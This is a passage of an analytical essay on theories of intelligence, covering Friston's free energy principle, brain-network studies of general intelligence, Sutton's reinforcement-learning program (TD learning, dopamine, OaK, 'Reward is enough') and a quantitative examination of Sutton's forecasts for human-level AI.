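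Say the hidden state is whether it rained last night, and the observation is a wet lawn. The chance of rain was 25%. The lawn has a 90% chance of being wet after rain and a 10% chance otherwise, because the neighbours sometimes leave a sprinkler on. The table gives the free energy of four possible beliefs. "Inaccuracy" is the accuracy with its sign reversed, so the two middle columns add up to the last one, apart from rounding.

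| Belief that it rained | Complexity | Inaccuracy | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| 75% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 1.39 | 0.11 | 1.49 |

Free energy is lowest at a 75% belief in rain, exactly the answer given by Bayes's rule, the standard rule for updating probabilities. Ignoring the lawn and staying at 25% has zero complexity but explains the water badly, while becoming certain of rain explains the water best but shifts the belief further than one wet lawn justifies. At 75%, the free energy equals the surprise, $-\ln 0.3$, because the overall probability of a wet lawn was 30%.

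Using Bayes's rule directly would be easier if there were only two possibilities. But thirty yes-or-no facts have more than a billion combinations, and a brain can't check them all. It could instead keep adjusting its beliefs in whichever direction lowers the free energy, much as training adjusts a neural network's weights to lower its error.

### Active inference

Perception lowers free energy by changing an animal's beliefs, and action can lower it by changing the world. Friston calls the combined account active inference. In his theory, preferences are a kind of expectation. A person's model assigns a high probability to being warm, so when they feel cold, they can make that prediction correct by putting on a coat.

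The agent chooses between plans by estimating the free energy each would lead to. Friston and colleagues show that this favours plans that are likely to bring preferred outcomes or provide information. In the example of the lawn, the agent believes with 75% confidence that it rained. If it looks at the lawn again, it learns nothing. If it looks at the street, which no sprinkler reaches, it will find out for certain whether it rained, an expected information gain of 0.56 on the same logarithmic scale as the table. If looking has no drawbacks and the agent has no other preferences at stake, it looks at the street. So curiosity follows from the formula, whereas designers of reinforcement-learning systems often have to add it separately.

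An old objection to Friston's theory is that a creature that tries to minimize surprise should find a dark, quiet room and never leave. Friston replies that no animal's model predicts a lifetime of darkness and hunger, so the room soon becomes surprising. This reply works by adjusting what the animal expects, which worries other critics.

They say that the free energy principle cannot be falsified. Friston and colleagues write that it applies to systems of every size, "from rocks to rockstars", and that everything that exists can be described as engaging in inference. If a rock satisfies the principle by lying still, we learn little about brains from the fact that they satisfy it too. And if a person does something that seems foolish, such as walking into a cold sea in January, a theorist can always suppose that the person's model assigned a high probability to cold water. Leike and Hutter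 showed a similar weakness in AIXI, where a suitable choice of prior can justify almost any behavior.

Friston accepts that the principle can't be falsified and doesn't think it matters. In a 2018 interview he compared it to Hamilton's principle of stationary action in physics, which nobody can disprove either. Researchers can only ask whether a particular system conforms to it. But they can test specific models of what an animal believes, what it prefers and how its brain cells carry out the calculation.

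This is a reasonable reply, but the comparison sets a high standard. Physicists value Hamilton's principle because, given the energies of a pendulum or a planet, they can use it to calculate the motion to many decimal places. Nobody can yet use the free-energy principle to predict from a person's brain what that person will do next. The principle is closer to a language for writing theories of intelligence than to a theory of intelligence, so we should judge it by the theories people manage to write in it.

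### The roadmap of 2022

Friston and colleagues wrote their paper for VERSES, an AI company in Los Angeles that funded the work. The paper ends with a table of stages and a time for each, which is rare in this literature.

| Stage | What the system does | Timeframe | Counting from December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentient | Chooses actions for information as well as for preferred outcomes | 2 years | End of 2024 |
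| Sophisticated | Plans by asking what it will come to believe | 4 years | End of 2026 |
| Sympathetic | Models the minds of others, and its own | 8 years | End of 2030 |
| Shared | Forms a network with other systems and people | 16 years | End of 2038 |

("Sentient" here means only that the system responds to its senses, not that it is conscious.) According to the paper, the theory and small demonstrations of the first stage already existed in 2022, so the two years were presumably for applying it on a large scale. That hasn't happened. The best-known demonstration since then is AXIOM, which researchers at VERSES published in 2025. It plans by active inference and learns simple video games from about 10,000 steps of play each, far fewer than deep reinforcement learning usually needs. This is a real achievement, but the games are much simpler than most things people do.

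The second stage is due this month. Friston and colleagues say it corresponds to what is popularly called artificial general intelligence, roughly human-level AI. But they define it by a style of planning that a small program could use without being able to do much. The stage as defined may be within reach, but if it means general intelligence in the popular sense, the forecast has failed for active inference, because no general system built on active inference competes with the leading AI models.

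Those models are trained neural networks, which Friston and colleagues put at stage zero of their roadmap. They wanted AI to grow by joining many small intelligences together, "rather than by merely adding more data, parameters, or layers". Much of what AI companies did next was to add more data, parameters and layers, and it worked much better than the roadmap suggested. Friston and colleagues also complained that such networks are largely black boxes, which is still true. Active inference would have an advantage here, because its designers write the system's model of the world explicitly and can inspect its beliefs. But this advantage will matter little until somebody builds an active inference system as capable as the neural networks.

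### Why some people score higher than others

Psychologists usually study intelligence by comparing people. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists use the term general intelligence, or *g*, for whatever explains this pattern. Aron Barbey of the University of Notre Dame developed the Network Neuroscience Theory, which attributes *g* to how the whole brain is organised rather than to any one region.

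In January 2026 Barbey's team published a test of it, *The network architecture of general intelligence in the human connectome* (Wilcox, Hemmatian and colleagues, 2026). The team used scans and test scores from 831 healthy young adults, and also examined an independent sample of 145 adults, according to a University of Notre Dame press release. They combined two kinds of scan, one that traces the brain's long-distance wiring and one that records which regions become active together while a person rests, and tried to predict each person's *g* from the resulting network.

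They report support for four predictions. Connections across the whole brain predicted *g* better than any single network did. People with higher scores relied more on weak, long-range connections, which act as shortcuts between distant regions. They also had more regions with high "modal control", where activity can push the brain into states it doesn't easily reach. Their brains were also more like a "small world", in which neighbours are tightly connected but any two regions are only a few steps apart. Petrova (2026), in *Scientists just mapped the brain architecture that underlies human intelligence*, points out that the data are correlational, so intellectual activity may change the wiring.

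Other results are less favourable. M. Fiona Molloy, Chandra Sripada and their colleagues at the University of Michigan studied 5,937 children and 847 adults, the adults drawn from the same scanning project as the 831. None of their nine measures of the whole network, including how "small-world" it was, had a meaningful relationship with general ability, but the connection patterns of particular regions did, according to *Global brain efficiency fails to predict general intelligence in large study* (Petrova, 2026). *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory* (Metzen, Stammen and colleagues, 2024) had also found no link between *g* and two whole-brain measures in more than 2,000 people. These studies used only scans of brain activity, while Barbey's team included the wiring, which may explain part of the disagreement. But *Structural and dynamic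 functional controllability* (Ng, Feusner and Hawco, 2026) used both and could not confirm a related hypothesis about which kinds of control go with which kinds of intelligence. The small-world claim in particular needs replication by another team.

The effects are also modest. *General cognitive function and the brain's structural connectome*, published in April 2026 and covering nearly 39,000 people, found that the strongest correlations between the brain's wiring and *g* approached 0.3. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for about 9% of the differences between people in *g*.

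Even if the effects were larger, an account of why people differ could leave out whatever they have in common. Someone who tests a thousand laptops of the same model might find that the fastest ones have the best cooling fans. That finding would be useful and would explain much of the difference in speed, but it wouldn't explain how a laptop adds numbers. The circuit that does the adding is the same in every laptop, so it correlates with nothing, and a study of differences would never find it. If all healthy human brains share the same basic method of learning, a comparison of 831 people will miss it for the same reason.

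Ramsey Wilcox, who led the study, seems to accept this. He said in the press release that the coordination his team found "does not carry out cognition itself" but sets the range of operations the brain can support. The Network Neuroscience Theory therefore describes conditions that favour thinking. Researchers could use it to rank all 831 people perfectly and still not know how any of them solved a problem on the test.

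## The reinforcement-learning account of intelligence

Richard Sutton wants to describe a basic method of learning that all healthy brains share. He and his colleagues at the University of Alberta think an agent can become intelligent through reinforcement learning. Their theory starts with a claim about what goals are.

### The reward hypothesis

Sutton's reward hypothesis is that anything we mean by a goal or purpose can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, which the agent receives over time. A chess player's reward might be 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, and a squirrel's might depend on nuts. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if one also accepts McCarthy's definition of intelligence in terms of achieving goals, then anyone who worked out how to maximise reward would have worked out how to build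 AI.

Bowling and colleagues also established which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, or between gambles on histories, and prove that a reward can express those preferences exactly when they meet five conditions:

1. Completeness. Given any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
2. Transitivity. If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
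3. Independence. If it prefers an apple to a banana, it prefers a coin toss for an apple or chocolate to the same toss for a banana or chocolate.
4. Continuity. If it likes apples best and chocolate least, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good to it as a banana.
5. Temporal indifference. Putting the same experience in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that experience.

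The first four conditions are the standard ones for rational choice, and they guarantee a score for each whole history. The fifth lets the agent collect that score step by step, as rewards that depend only on its latest experience.

Completeness excludes some goals people seem to have. A judge torn between justice and mercy isn't indifferent between them, because a little more mercy wouldn't settle the matter. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that researchers who use rewards should keep this restriction in mind and stay open to other ways of describing goals.

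### Value functions and temporal-difference learning

Rewards often arrive long after the actions that led to them. A chess player may win on move 40 because of something she did on move 12. The agent therefore learns a value function, $V$, which estimates how much reward will follow from each state. Later rewards usually count for less, so the agent multiplies each reward by a discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay.

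The agent could wait until the end of the game to correct its estimates. In temporal-difference (TD) learning, which Sutton and Andrew Barto developed in the early 1980s, it corrects each estimate by comparing it with the next one:

$$\delta = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s), \qquad V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,\delta$$

Here $s$ is the present state, $s'$ is the next state, $r$ is the reward received between them, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The prediction error $\delta$ is positive when things turn out better than the agent expected.

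Sutton explained this to Patel with the example of capturing a piece in chess. Suppose a player puts her chance of winning at 0.5, captures a rook, and now puts it at 0.8. She hasn't won yet, so $r = 0$, and with $\gamma = 1$ the error is $0 + 0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. If $\alpha = 0.1$, the value of the earlier position rises from 0.5 to 0.53. The positive error also makes her more likely to choose that capture again. Over many games, the corrections spread back from the final result to the moves that led to it.

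### Dopamine and prediction error

In the 1990s, neuroscientists found something very like $\delta$ in the brain. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, analysed recordings from monkeys' dopamine neurons, the brain cells that release dopamine. When a small light came on, a monkey had to touch a lever to get a drop of fruit juice.

TD learning makes a definite prediction about this task. Suppose the juice is worth 1, the light comes on without warning, $\gamma = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.5$. On the first trial the light has a value of 0, so the juice produces an error of 1, and the value of the light rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light produces an error of 0.5, and so does the juice, which is now only 0.5 better than expected.

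| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice is due |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| After long training | 1 | 0 |
| After long training, but no juice | 1 | −1 |

The neurons behaved much like this. Before training, most of them fired a burst just after the juice arrived. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. When the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice should have come. Sutton and Barto had based their algorithm on animal behaviour, but they hadn't designed it to match the firing of single cells.

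Later experiments tested whether dopamine causes learning or merely accompanies it. A rat that already knows a light predicts food will learn nothing about a sound added to the light, because the food is no surprise and $\delta$ is zero. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers artificially activated dopamine neurons in rats in this situation. The rats did learn about the added cue, as they should if dopamine acts as the error signal.

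The basic theory has needed changes, though. Only 55 to 80% of the neurons in the original recordings responded in this way, and Dudhabhate and Costa report that dopamine neurons connected to different parts of the brain often do different things. In 2013, researchers found that dopamine rises gradually as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the basic theory predicts no error then. Theorists can account for this by assuming that value climbs more and more steeply near the goal.

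Sadacca, Jones and Schoenbaum (2016), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors*, found that rats' dopamine neurons also respond to cues never paired with a reward, if the rat can infer their value from other things it knows. Basic TD learning can't make this inference, but an agent with a model of its world can, and Sutton thinks an intelligent agent needs such a model anyway.

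A mouse study from February 2026, *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, is a more serious challenge. It found that the amount mice learn from each reward is proportional to the time between rewards. Sixty rewards a minute apart would therefore teach a mouse no more than six rewards ten minutes apart, whereas in standard models more pairings produce more learning. The study explains its results with a model in which the animal looks back from a reward for its cause. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* describes one such model, ANCCR, in which dopamine signals that one event probably caused another, rather than a prediction error.

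Even so, few theories of intelligence have matched the activity of single brain cells this closely. TD learning also does well on the requirement that a theory cover both brains and machines, since programmers have used it to train game-playing programs. But it explains only how an agent learns what is good, and an intelligent agent also has to know what its actions will do.

### World models and options

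An infant can use a value function to judge whether things are going well. To work out what will happen if she lets go of her rattle, she also needs a transition model, which predicts the next state and reward from the present state and an action.

This model is one of four parts of the basic agent described in *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022). Perception condenses the agent's experience into a state, the policy chooses an action, and the value function estimates how well things are going. These three parts must work at every moment. In the background, the agent plans by using its model to predict the result of a possible action, evaluating that result with its value function and adjusting its policy. Patel worried that reward carries too little information to teach anyone a job. Sutton replied that an agent learns its model from everything it senses,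 and that reward is a small but crucial part of this.

Planning a day one muscle twitch at a time would be hopeless, so the agent needs options. An option is a way of behaving together with a rule for when to stop, such as "shake the rattle until it makes a sound" or "walk to the shop". The agent can learn a model of an option that predicts where the agent will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. It can then plan with the option as if it were a single action.

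There are endless possible options, and most are useless. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton, Machado and colleagues, 2022) shows how much the choice matters in a simulated world of two rooms joined by a doorway. The agent starts in the first room and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal in the second. Each step in a patch between the start and the doorway gives a reward of −1. One option takes the shortest route to the doorway, straight through the patch, and another goes round it. With an accurate model of the option that goes round, the planner found the best route much faster than with single steps alone. It was slower than with single steps alone when given the shortest-route option, perhaps because that route is rarely part of a good plan. An agent should therefore take its overall reward into account even when it practises a smaller task.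 But the researchers chose the doorway as a subgoal, and an intelligent agent would have to find its own subgoals.

### OaK: from a new feature to a plan

Sutton designed the OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture to make that possible. In an abstract for a talk at MIT's Computer Science and AI Laboratory, he lists five steps. He also illustrates the idea with a video of a baby exploring toys, so the steps below use the example of an infant with a rattle.

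1. Create a new feature. The infant hears a rattling noise and comes to recognise it as a distinct thing.
2. Pose a subproblem. Can she make the noise happen again?
3. Learn to solve it. She waves, drops and bangs the toy until she has an option that works, which is to grip it, shake it and stop when it rattles.
4. Learn a model of the solution. If the toy is within reach, she will hear the noise a few seconds from now, and her father will probably look round.
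5. Plan with the model. When she wants her father's attention, she can treat shaking the rattle as one step and compare it with crying.

Her father's reaction can then become a new feature, and the process starts again. OaK also keeps checking which features, options and models help with planning, and replaces the ones that don't. The General Problem Solver set itself subgoals too, but only when something blocked its goal. An OaK agent sets itself problems before it needs the answers, which is why Sutton regards play as central to intelligence.

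The first step is the least developed. The phrase "comes to recognise it" leaves out most of the difficulty, because nothing in the stream of sound the infant hears marks the rattle as worth noticing. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) names the creation of new features from old ones and continual learning as the two technical problems that OaK still faces.

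### Why the agent can't stop learning

Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed argue from what they call the big world hypothesis, that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. One reason is that the world contains other agents. If two minds are equally complex, neither can hold a complete model of the other. An agent's knowledge is therefore always a rough approximation suited to its part of the world, and the agent has to keep adjusting that knowledge as it moves or as things change. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can learn to walk again by watching their feet.

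Neural networks are bad at this because new learning tends to overwrite old, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. After long training, a network may also lose much of its ability to learn. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 podcast, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and describes two remedies. One is to give every weight its own step size, the $\alpha$ of the TD rule, and have the network learn these step sizes. Most would be tiny, so a new example would change only the few weights relevant to it. The other is an algorithm called continual backprop, which keeps adding random units because ordinary training gradually uses up the variety in the initial random weights. Further training then determines which of the new units are useful.

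At MIT in May 2026, Sutton said that researchers had needed reliable continual learning for 40 years and that "we don't have it yet". He gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of OaK. Anyone judging the theory today must therefore rely on tests of its parts, mostly in very small worlds, and on the plausibility of the whole.

The Alberta Plan of 2022 was meant to guide research for the next five to ten years, until some time between 2027 and 2032. According to Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’* (2022), Sutton called the plan "a direct run" at understanding intelligence. It has twelve steps. The first six develop methods of continual learning, the next ones add planning, and OaK is step eleven. In the last step, an agent increases the intelligence of a person or another machine. Researchers don't have to take the steps in order,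 but Sutton considers step two, continual deep learning, almost the most important because it makes the others possible. Four years after the plan, he still only hopes to achieve that step "in the next couple years".

Sutton has also tried different ways to organise the work. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reported that he intended to set up a non-profit, OpenMind Research, to carry out the plan after DeepMind closed its Alberta office. He and Javed have since founded a company, Oak Lab. They want to build a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses. Javed says that this is impossible with current technology but could be feasible in five to ten years. Sutton supports this by calculating that computers double in efficiency every 18 months and so improve a hundredfold in ten years. To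 reach 20 watts in ten years, such a mind would have to run on 2,000 watts today. The same trend gives only a tenfold improvement in five years, so reaching 20 watts by then would require a machine that already runs on 200 watts.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton wants to build as little as possible into his agent because of how he reads the history of AI. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", he argued that researchers keep putting their own knowledge into their programs, which helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but progress then stalls. Eventually a more general method overtakes these programs by using more computation for search and learning. His examples include computer chess and computer vision. In vision, programs that learned how to process images outperformed programs whose builders had specified how to find edges.

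Computers get cheaper every year, while a researcher's knowledge of chess improves slowly if at all. The method that makes better use of cheap computation should therefore perform better in the long run, even if it starts out much worse.

This advice for engineers also affects what a theory of intelligence has to contain. Chess openings, edges and rattles are details of an endlessly complicated world. If a general method can learn about all of them, the theory needs to cover only the method. Sutton told his audience at MIT that he could imagine a core design of "something like five pages of code", unlike Windows, which would fill many books. Bengio similarly proposed that a few principles could explain intelligence, though Minsky would have disagreed.

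Sutton told Patel that the bitter lesson is an observation about 70 years of history and needn't hold for the next 70. He also sees no reason in principle why built-in knowledge and learning should conflict. Even if five pages of code could produce a mind, people might not understand that mind. Lillicrap and Kording made the same point about trained networks. OaK might be easier to understand than most networks, because every option comes with the subproblem it was learned to solve, so an engineer could look up what the option is for. That would help less if the subproblem referred to a feature that nobody could name.

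### "Reward is enough"

The reward hypothesis is only about how to describe goals. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the bolder claim that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A squirrel, for example, doesn't need a separate goal for each ability, because avoiding hunger already requires perception to identify good nuts, planning to decide where to bury them, memory to find them again, and some social intelligence to mislead other squirrels about where they are.

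Silver and colleagues think that almost any reward would produce intelligence in a rich enough environment. An agent that got one point for every round pebble it collected would have to learn about beaches and tides, then how to persuade people to help, and eventually perhaps how to run a pebble company. Their main evidence is AlphaZero, which received a reward only at the end of each game and still developed openings, tactics and a sense of when to play safe. The abilities are supposed to appear without anyone rewarding them directly, so the claim excludes the trivial case in which a designer produces language by rewarding every correct sentence.

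Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that a single number can't represent every goal. Silver and colleagues had written that a reward can combine several objectives by weighting them. But suppose a kitchen robot can cook three meals. The first scores 10 for health and 0 for taste, the second scores 0 for health and 10 for taste, and the third scores 4 for both. With any weights that add up to 1, one of the first two meals gets at least 5 and the third gets 4, so the robot never cooks the balanced meal, which most people would want. The designer could avoid this by rewarding the lower of the two scores instead.

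Strict priorities are harder to deal with. Suppose the robot must never accept any risk of injuring a child, however small, for a cleaner floor. No reward can express this goal exactly, because it violates Bowling and colleagues' fourth condition, which requires some probability of injury to be low enough for a clean floor to be worth the risk. One could reply that people only claim to have such goals, since parents accept a small risk of injury when they drive their children to the cinema. I think that reply works for many cases, but it changes the hypothesis from a claim about all goals to one about the goals of reasonably consistent agents.

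Vamplew and colleagues also point out that animals don't seem to have a single reward signal. An animal has to respond to pain at once but can leave hunger for hours or days, and separate systems in the body handle each. Silver and colleagues suggest that reproductive success could be the single reward behind all these drives. Vamplew and colleagues accept that evolution optimises for reproduction, but reply that animals pursue food, warmth and company as ends in themselves.

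Other critics say the hypothesis explains too little. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless" and says that Silver and colleagues support it mainly by repeating it. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, considers it an incomplete framework that revives radical behaviourism. Silver and colleagues had already answered this comparison by noting that their agents can build and use internal states, which behaviourists left out.

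"Reward is enough" is harder to defend against the charge of incompleteness. By its own account, it doesn't address how an agent can maximise reward effectively, and it offers no guarantee about how much experience the agent would need. It therefore stays at Marr's top level, as AIXI does. It can explain why a squirrel has a memory, but an engineer would learn almost nothing from it about how to build such a memory. OaK is Sutton's attempt to supply the missing procedure, so the value of "Reward is enough" as a theory depends heavily on whether OaK or something like it works.

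### Sutton on large language models

Sutton calls LLMs an amazing scientific breakthrough, because hardly anyone expected neural networks to master language. But he told Sequoia Capital that fluent language is only "like 20 percent or a quarter of intelligence", an estimate not based on any measurement. He gave language less weight in 2025, when he told Patel that it was a small veneer and that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding people.

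He complains that an LLM learns what a person would say, not what will happen, and that its weights stay the same when something unexpected happens. Patel objected that a model working on a mathematics problem can notice that its approach is failing and start again. Javed accepts that new text changes a model's internal state, but he wants the weights to change too, so that one user could teach a model something lasting. He mentions Cursor, a programming tool whose code-completion model is updated regularly, though from the combined data of many users.

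Sutton also sees LLMs as both an example of the Bitter Lesson and a counterexample. They improved enormously with more computation, but they depend on text that people wrote, and he expects that supply to limit them.

Mathematics provides the best case against Sutton. In 2021 Silver and colleagues argued that learning from a fixed collection of data may be enough only for problems whose solutions are already largely in the data. By 2025 LLMs had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 AI systems produced new proofs that they could not have copied from their training data. Sutton replies that mathematics is special because its rules are known. A proof checker such as Lean shows exactly what follows from each step, so the machine doesn't have to learn a model of its world before it can plan.

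That reply is weaker for programming, where many designs meet the same specification and some are much better than others. Patel pointed out that coding agents have become better at choosing designs that developers like. Sutton answered that nothing in the learning algorithm makes a network generalise well, and that people adjust these systems until they do. He may be right that the generalisation comes from people's adjustments, but the systems still work.

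These successes undermine Sutton's claim that human text is the wrong place to start, but they don't count against reward itself. As Patel noted, developers can take a model that has learned from human text and use reinforcement learning to give it the goal of solving hard problems. Reward then plays part of the role Sutton gives it. He still expects agents that learn from their own experience to overtake LLMs, but he won't have a large OaK agent to compare with them until continual learning works reliably.

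## Sutton's forecast: one chance in four by 2030, even odds by 2040

Long before he founded a company to build OaK, Sutton forecast when human-level AI would arrive. He spoke in San Juan on 3 January 2015, according to the programme in the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), at a meeting of AI researchers and experts in economics, law and ethics. He wrote in his slides that no one knows when human-level AI will first be created, but his educated guess was a 25% chance by 2030, a 50% chance by 2040 and a 10% chance of never, which leaves 40% for some time after 2040.

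### One date for a theory and a machine

In his slides, Sutton defines the creation of human-level AI as the point when people understand what intelligence is and how it works well enough to design their own intellectual equals. The term usually means a machine with certain abilities, but his definition excludes a capable machine that nobody understands, as well as a theory that nobody can build from.

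The chance of two things both happening can't be higher than the chance of either one. Sutton must therefore have given a theory and capable machines each at least a 25% chance by 2030, but we can't tell from his figure how much higher either estimate was. He could have given machines a 50% chance, with even odds that a theory would also be found if they were built, or given machines a 25% chance and assumed that a theory was certain to be found if they were.

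The second is closer to how Sutton talks. In 2025 he told Patel that we understand designed intelligence, unlike the intelligence of our children. Anyone who thinks all intelligent machines will be designed in this sense needs only one date for both building them and understanding them. But engineers design a neural network's training, not the weights it produces, so by Sutton's own contrast an LLM is in some ways more like a child than a designed machine.

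His wording of the event has also changed. In *The Future of AI*, the abstract of a 2016 talk, Sutton looked forward to people understanding the principles of intelligence "and how they can be embodied in machines", which someone could in theory do on paper. By April 2022, according to Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), the goal was to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence". The later goal is to surpass human intelligence rather than just match it, and people could reach it by improving themselves. These differences make a forecast stated as a percentage hard to check.

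### What the percentages imply for each year

Suppose the chance of success is the same every year from 2015 to 2030, and call it $h$. The chance of fifteen years without success is then $(1-h)^{15}$, which Sutton puts at 75%, so

$$h = 1 - 0.75^{1/15} \approx 1.9\%$$

Over the next ten years the chance that it still hasn't happened falls from 75% to 50%. The same calculation, $1 - (0.50/0.75)^{1/10}$, gives about 4% a year. Sutton therefore expected the yearly chance to roughly double around 2030. By his figures, if 2030 passes without success, the chance of success by 2040 will be 25 out of the remaining 75, or one in three.

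Sutton said without qualification that human-level AI is possible, but he put the chance that it will eventually happen at "say 90%", because humanity might destroy itself first. He thought it unlikely that anybody could successfully forbid the work. So his 10% for "never" seems to include nothing for the possibility that people survive, keep looking and never find the principles.

### The grounds for the dates

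He expected success soon mainly because computing keeps getting cheaper. The slides include a chart by Hans Moravec that shows the computing power $1,000 buys doubling every 18 months. At that rate it grows about a thousandfold in 15 years and a hundred-thousandfold in 25.

This is good evidence that machines will improve, and so are the slides' four examples of what Sutton later called the Bitter Lesson (chess, Go, language and vision). The examples are much weaker evidence that people will find a theory of intelligence, because machines became good at chess and at recognising objects without anyone first working out how people do either. Sutton could reply that he only wants people to find general principles and let data and computation determine the rest, which he calls "meta-design". Cheaper computing does let researchers test more candidate principles at a realistic size, but somebody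 still has to think of those principles.

Sutton separated hardware from algorithms in a 2017 interview, Synced's *Interview with Dr.Richard Sutton*. He said people had long expected enough computing power for strong AI by 2030, but that it also needed algorithms. He thought the field might have these by 2030 too, but said that even if the hardware was adequate by then, the smartest researchers might need ten more years to catch up. This would explain why his forecast has two dates, 2030 for the hardware and 2040 for the ideas. The first date comes from a measurable trend, but he gave no basis for the extra ten years. McCarthy would have objected that nobody can predict when the ideas will come without knowing how many are missing.

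In the same interview, Sutton said the key problem was getting a machine to learn how its world works and then plan with what it has learned. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could plan, but its builders had given it the rules. In 2026 Sutton told Sequoia Capital that planning with a learned model was still the big ability missing from the field. He said he knew of no example, but that there probably was one. DeepMind's later program MuZero is an example, since it learned its own model of each game and planned with it. Javed narrowed the claim to planning with abstractions that the system discovered for itself. Even this narrower claim means that Sutton and Javed still consider the main obstacle unsolved after nine years.

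Sutton's second reason is that people are biological machines and can be reverse engineered. It is the only one of his reasons directly about understanding, but it includes no date. As part of the same argument, Sutton expects designers to improve on the human mind once they understand it, because they can use materials that evolution never had and try things out much faster than biology can.

Sutton's third ground was economic. He thought AI would be so valuable, and wanted by so many independent groups, that nobody could stop its development. That has happened much as he expected. But customers pay for what a machine can do, so a company has a reason to fund a theory only if it expects the theory to produce a better machine sooner than trial and error would. Javed told Sequoia Capital that the kind of algorithm he and Sutton want would probably perform worse than existing ones at first,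 and that the big laboratories are too tied to their products to accept this. If he is right, commercial pressure may even delay the theory.

In a speech at the World AI Conference in July 2026, Sutton credited AI with new industries and great economic value, but said the science of intelligence was not advancing quickly because there was very little systematic understanding. This account comes from a Chinese text of the speech, 新浪财经's *萨顿：现在的 AI 还不算真智能（超冷静发言）* (2026).

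### The Go champion of 2025

The date of one projection in the slides has already arrived. A chart shows the playing strength of the best Go programs, which had risen steadily since the mid-2000s, when programmers adopted Monte Carlo tree search, a method that judges a move by playing out many sample games from it. According to a note on the chart, "projecting the trend suggests" a computer will be world champion in 2025.

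AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, in March 2016, fourteen months after the talk. It beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. The ten-year forecast was therefore eight or nine years too late.

Sutton was unusually well placed to see this coming. Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, spoke at the same conference the next day, and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, was Sutton's former student. RLAI's *Annual 2016* (2016), a report from Sutton's laboratory, lists DeepMind's January 2016 publication as the third landmark success in twelve months, after programs that mastered Atari games and a form of poker.

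The trend line extrapolated the pace of improvement that tree search had set. AlphaGo combined tree search with deep learning and reinforcement learning, both of which Sutton had described in the same talk. He told Patel that AlphaGo was in some sense just a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the 1990s, with an additional innovation in the search. A new version, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and trained for just 72 hours, starting from the rules. Sutton was very excited by it, according to steve.blog (2017).

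The miss suggests that Sutton isn't a habitual optimist like Simon, whose chess forecast was thirty years too early. But it is also a reason to be cautious about forecast dates. The Go projection was badly wrong even though everyone agreed on what would count as winning and there was a decade of measurements to extrapolate from. Nobody has comparable measurements of progress towards a theory of intelligence.

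### The same odds with fewer years left

In the summer of 2022, Sutton again put the chance of someone creating an AI "not unlike human beings" by 2030 at about one in four, Amii reported. He gave the same estimate in 2025, with even odds by 2040, in BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”*. Because 2030 was closer by then, repeating the 25% forecast implied a higher chance for each remaining year.

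In July 2026 he gave a different figure. Someone at the World AI Conference asked him when learning from experience would have its "ChatGPT moment". He replied that there was a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2040. He called this his standard prediction (金, 2026, *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？*).

| Year of forecast | What is supposed to happen | Chance by 2030 | Implied yearly chance until 2030 | Implied yearly chance, 2030–2040 |
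|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | People understand intelligence well enough to create their equals | 25% | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| 2022 | Someone can create an AI "not unlike human beings" | 25% | 3.5% | No figure for 2040 |
| 2025 | Someone can create human-like intelligence | 25% | 5.6% | 4.0% |
| 2026 | People understand intelligence at a deep level | 10% | 2.6% | 5.7% |

If Sutton had kept to his original rate of 1.9% a year, he would have given a 14% chance by 2030 when he spoke in 2022, and 9% in 2025. A forecaster can reasonably avoid lowering the odds if enough good news arrives. But much of the AI news in those years concerned LLMs, and Sutton told BetaKit that he didn't think they would lead to full intelligence. He also told IBM, in *AIに学習を教えた男によれば、人間レベルの知能は思っているよりも近い*, that breakthroughs were still needed and that more computing power was useful but not the core of intelligence.

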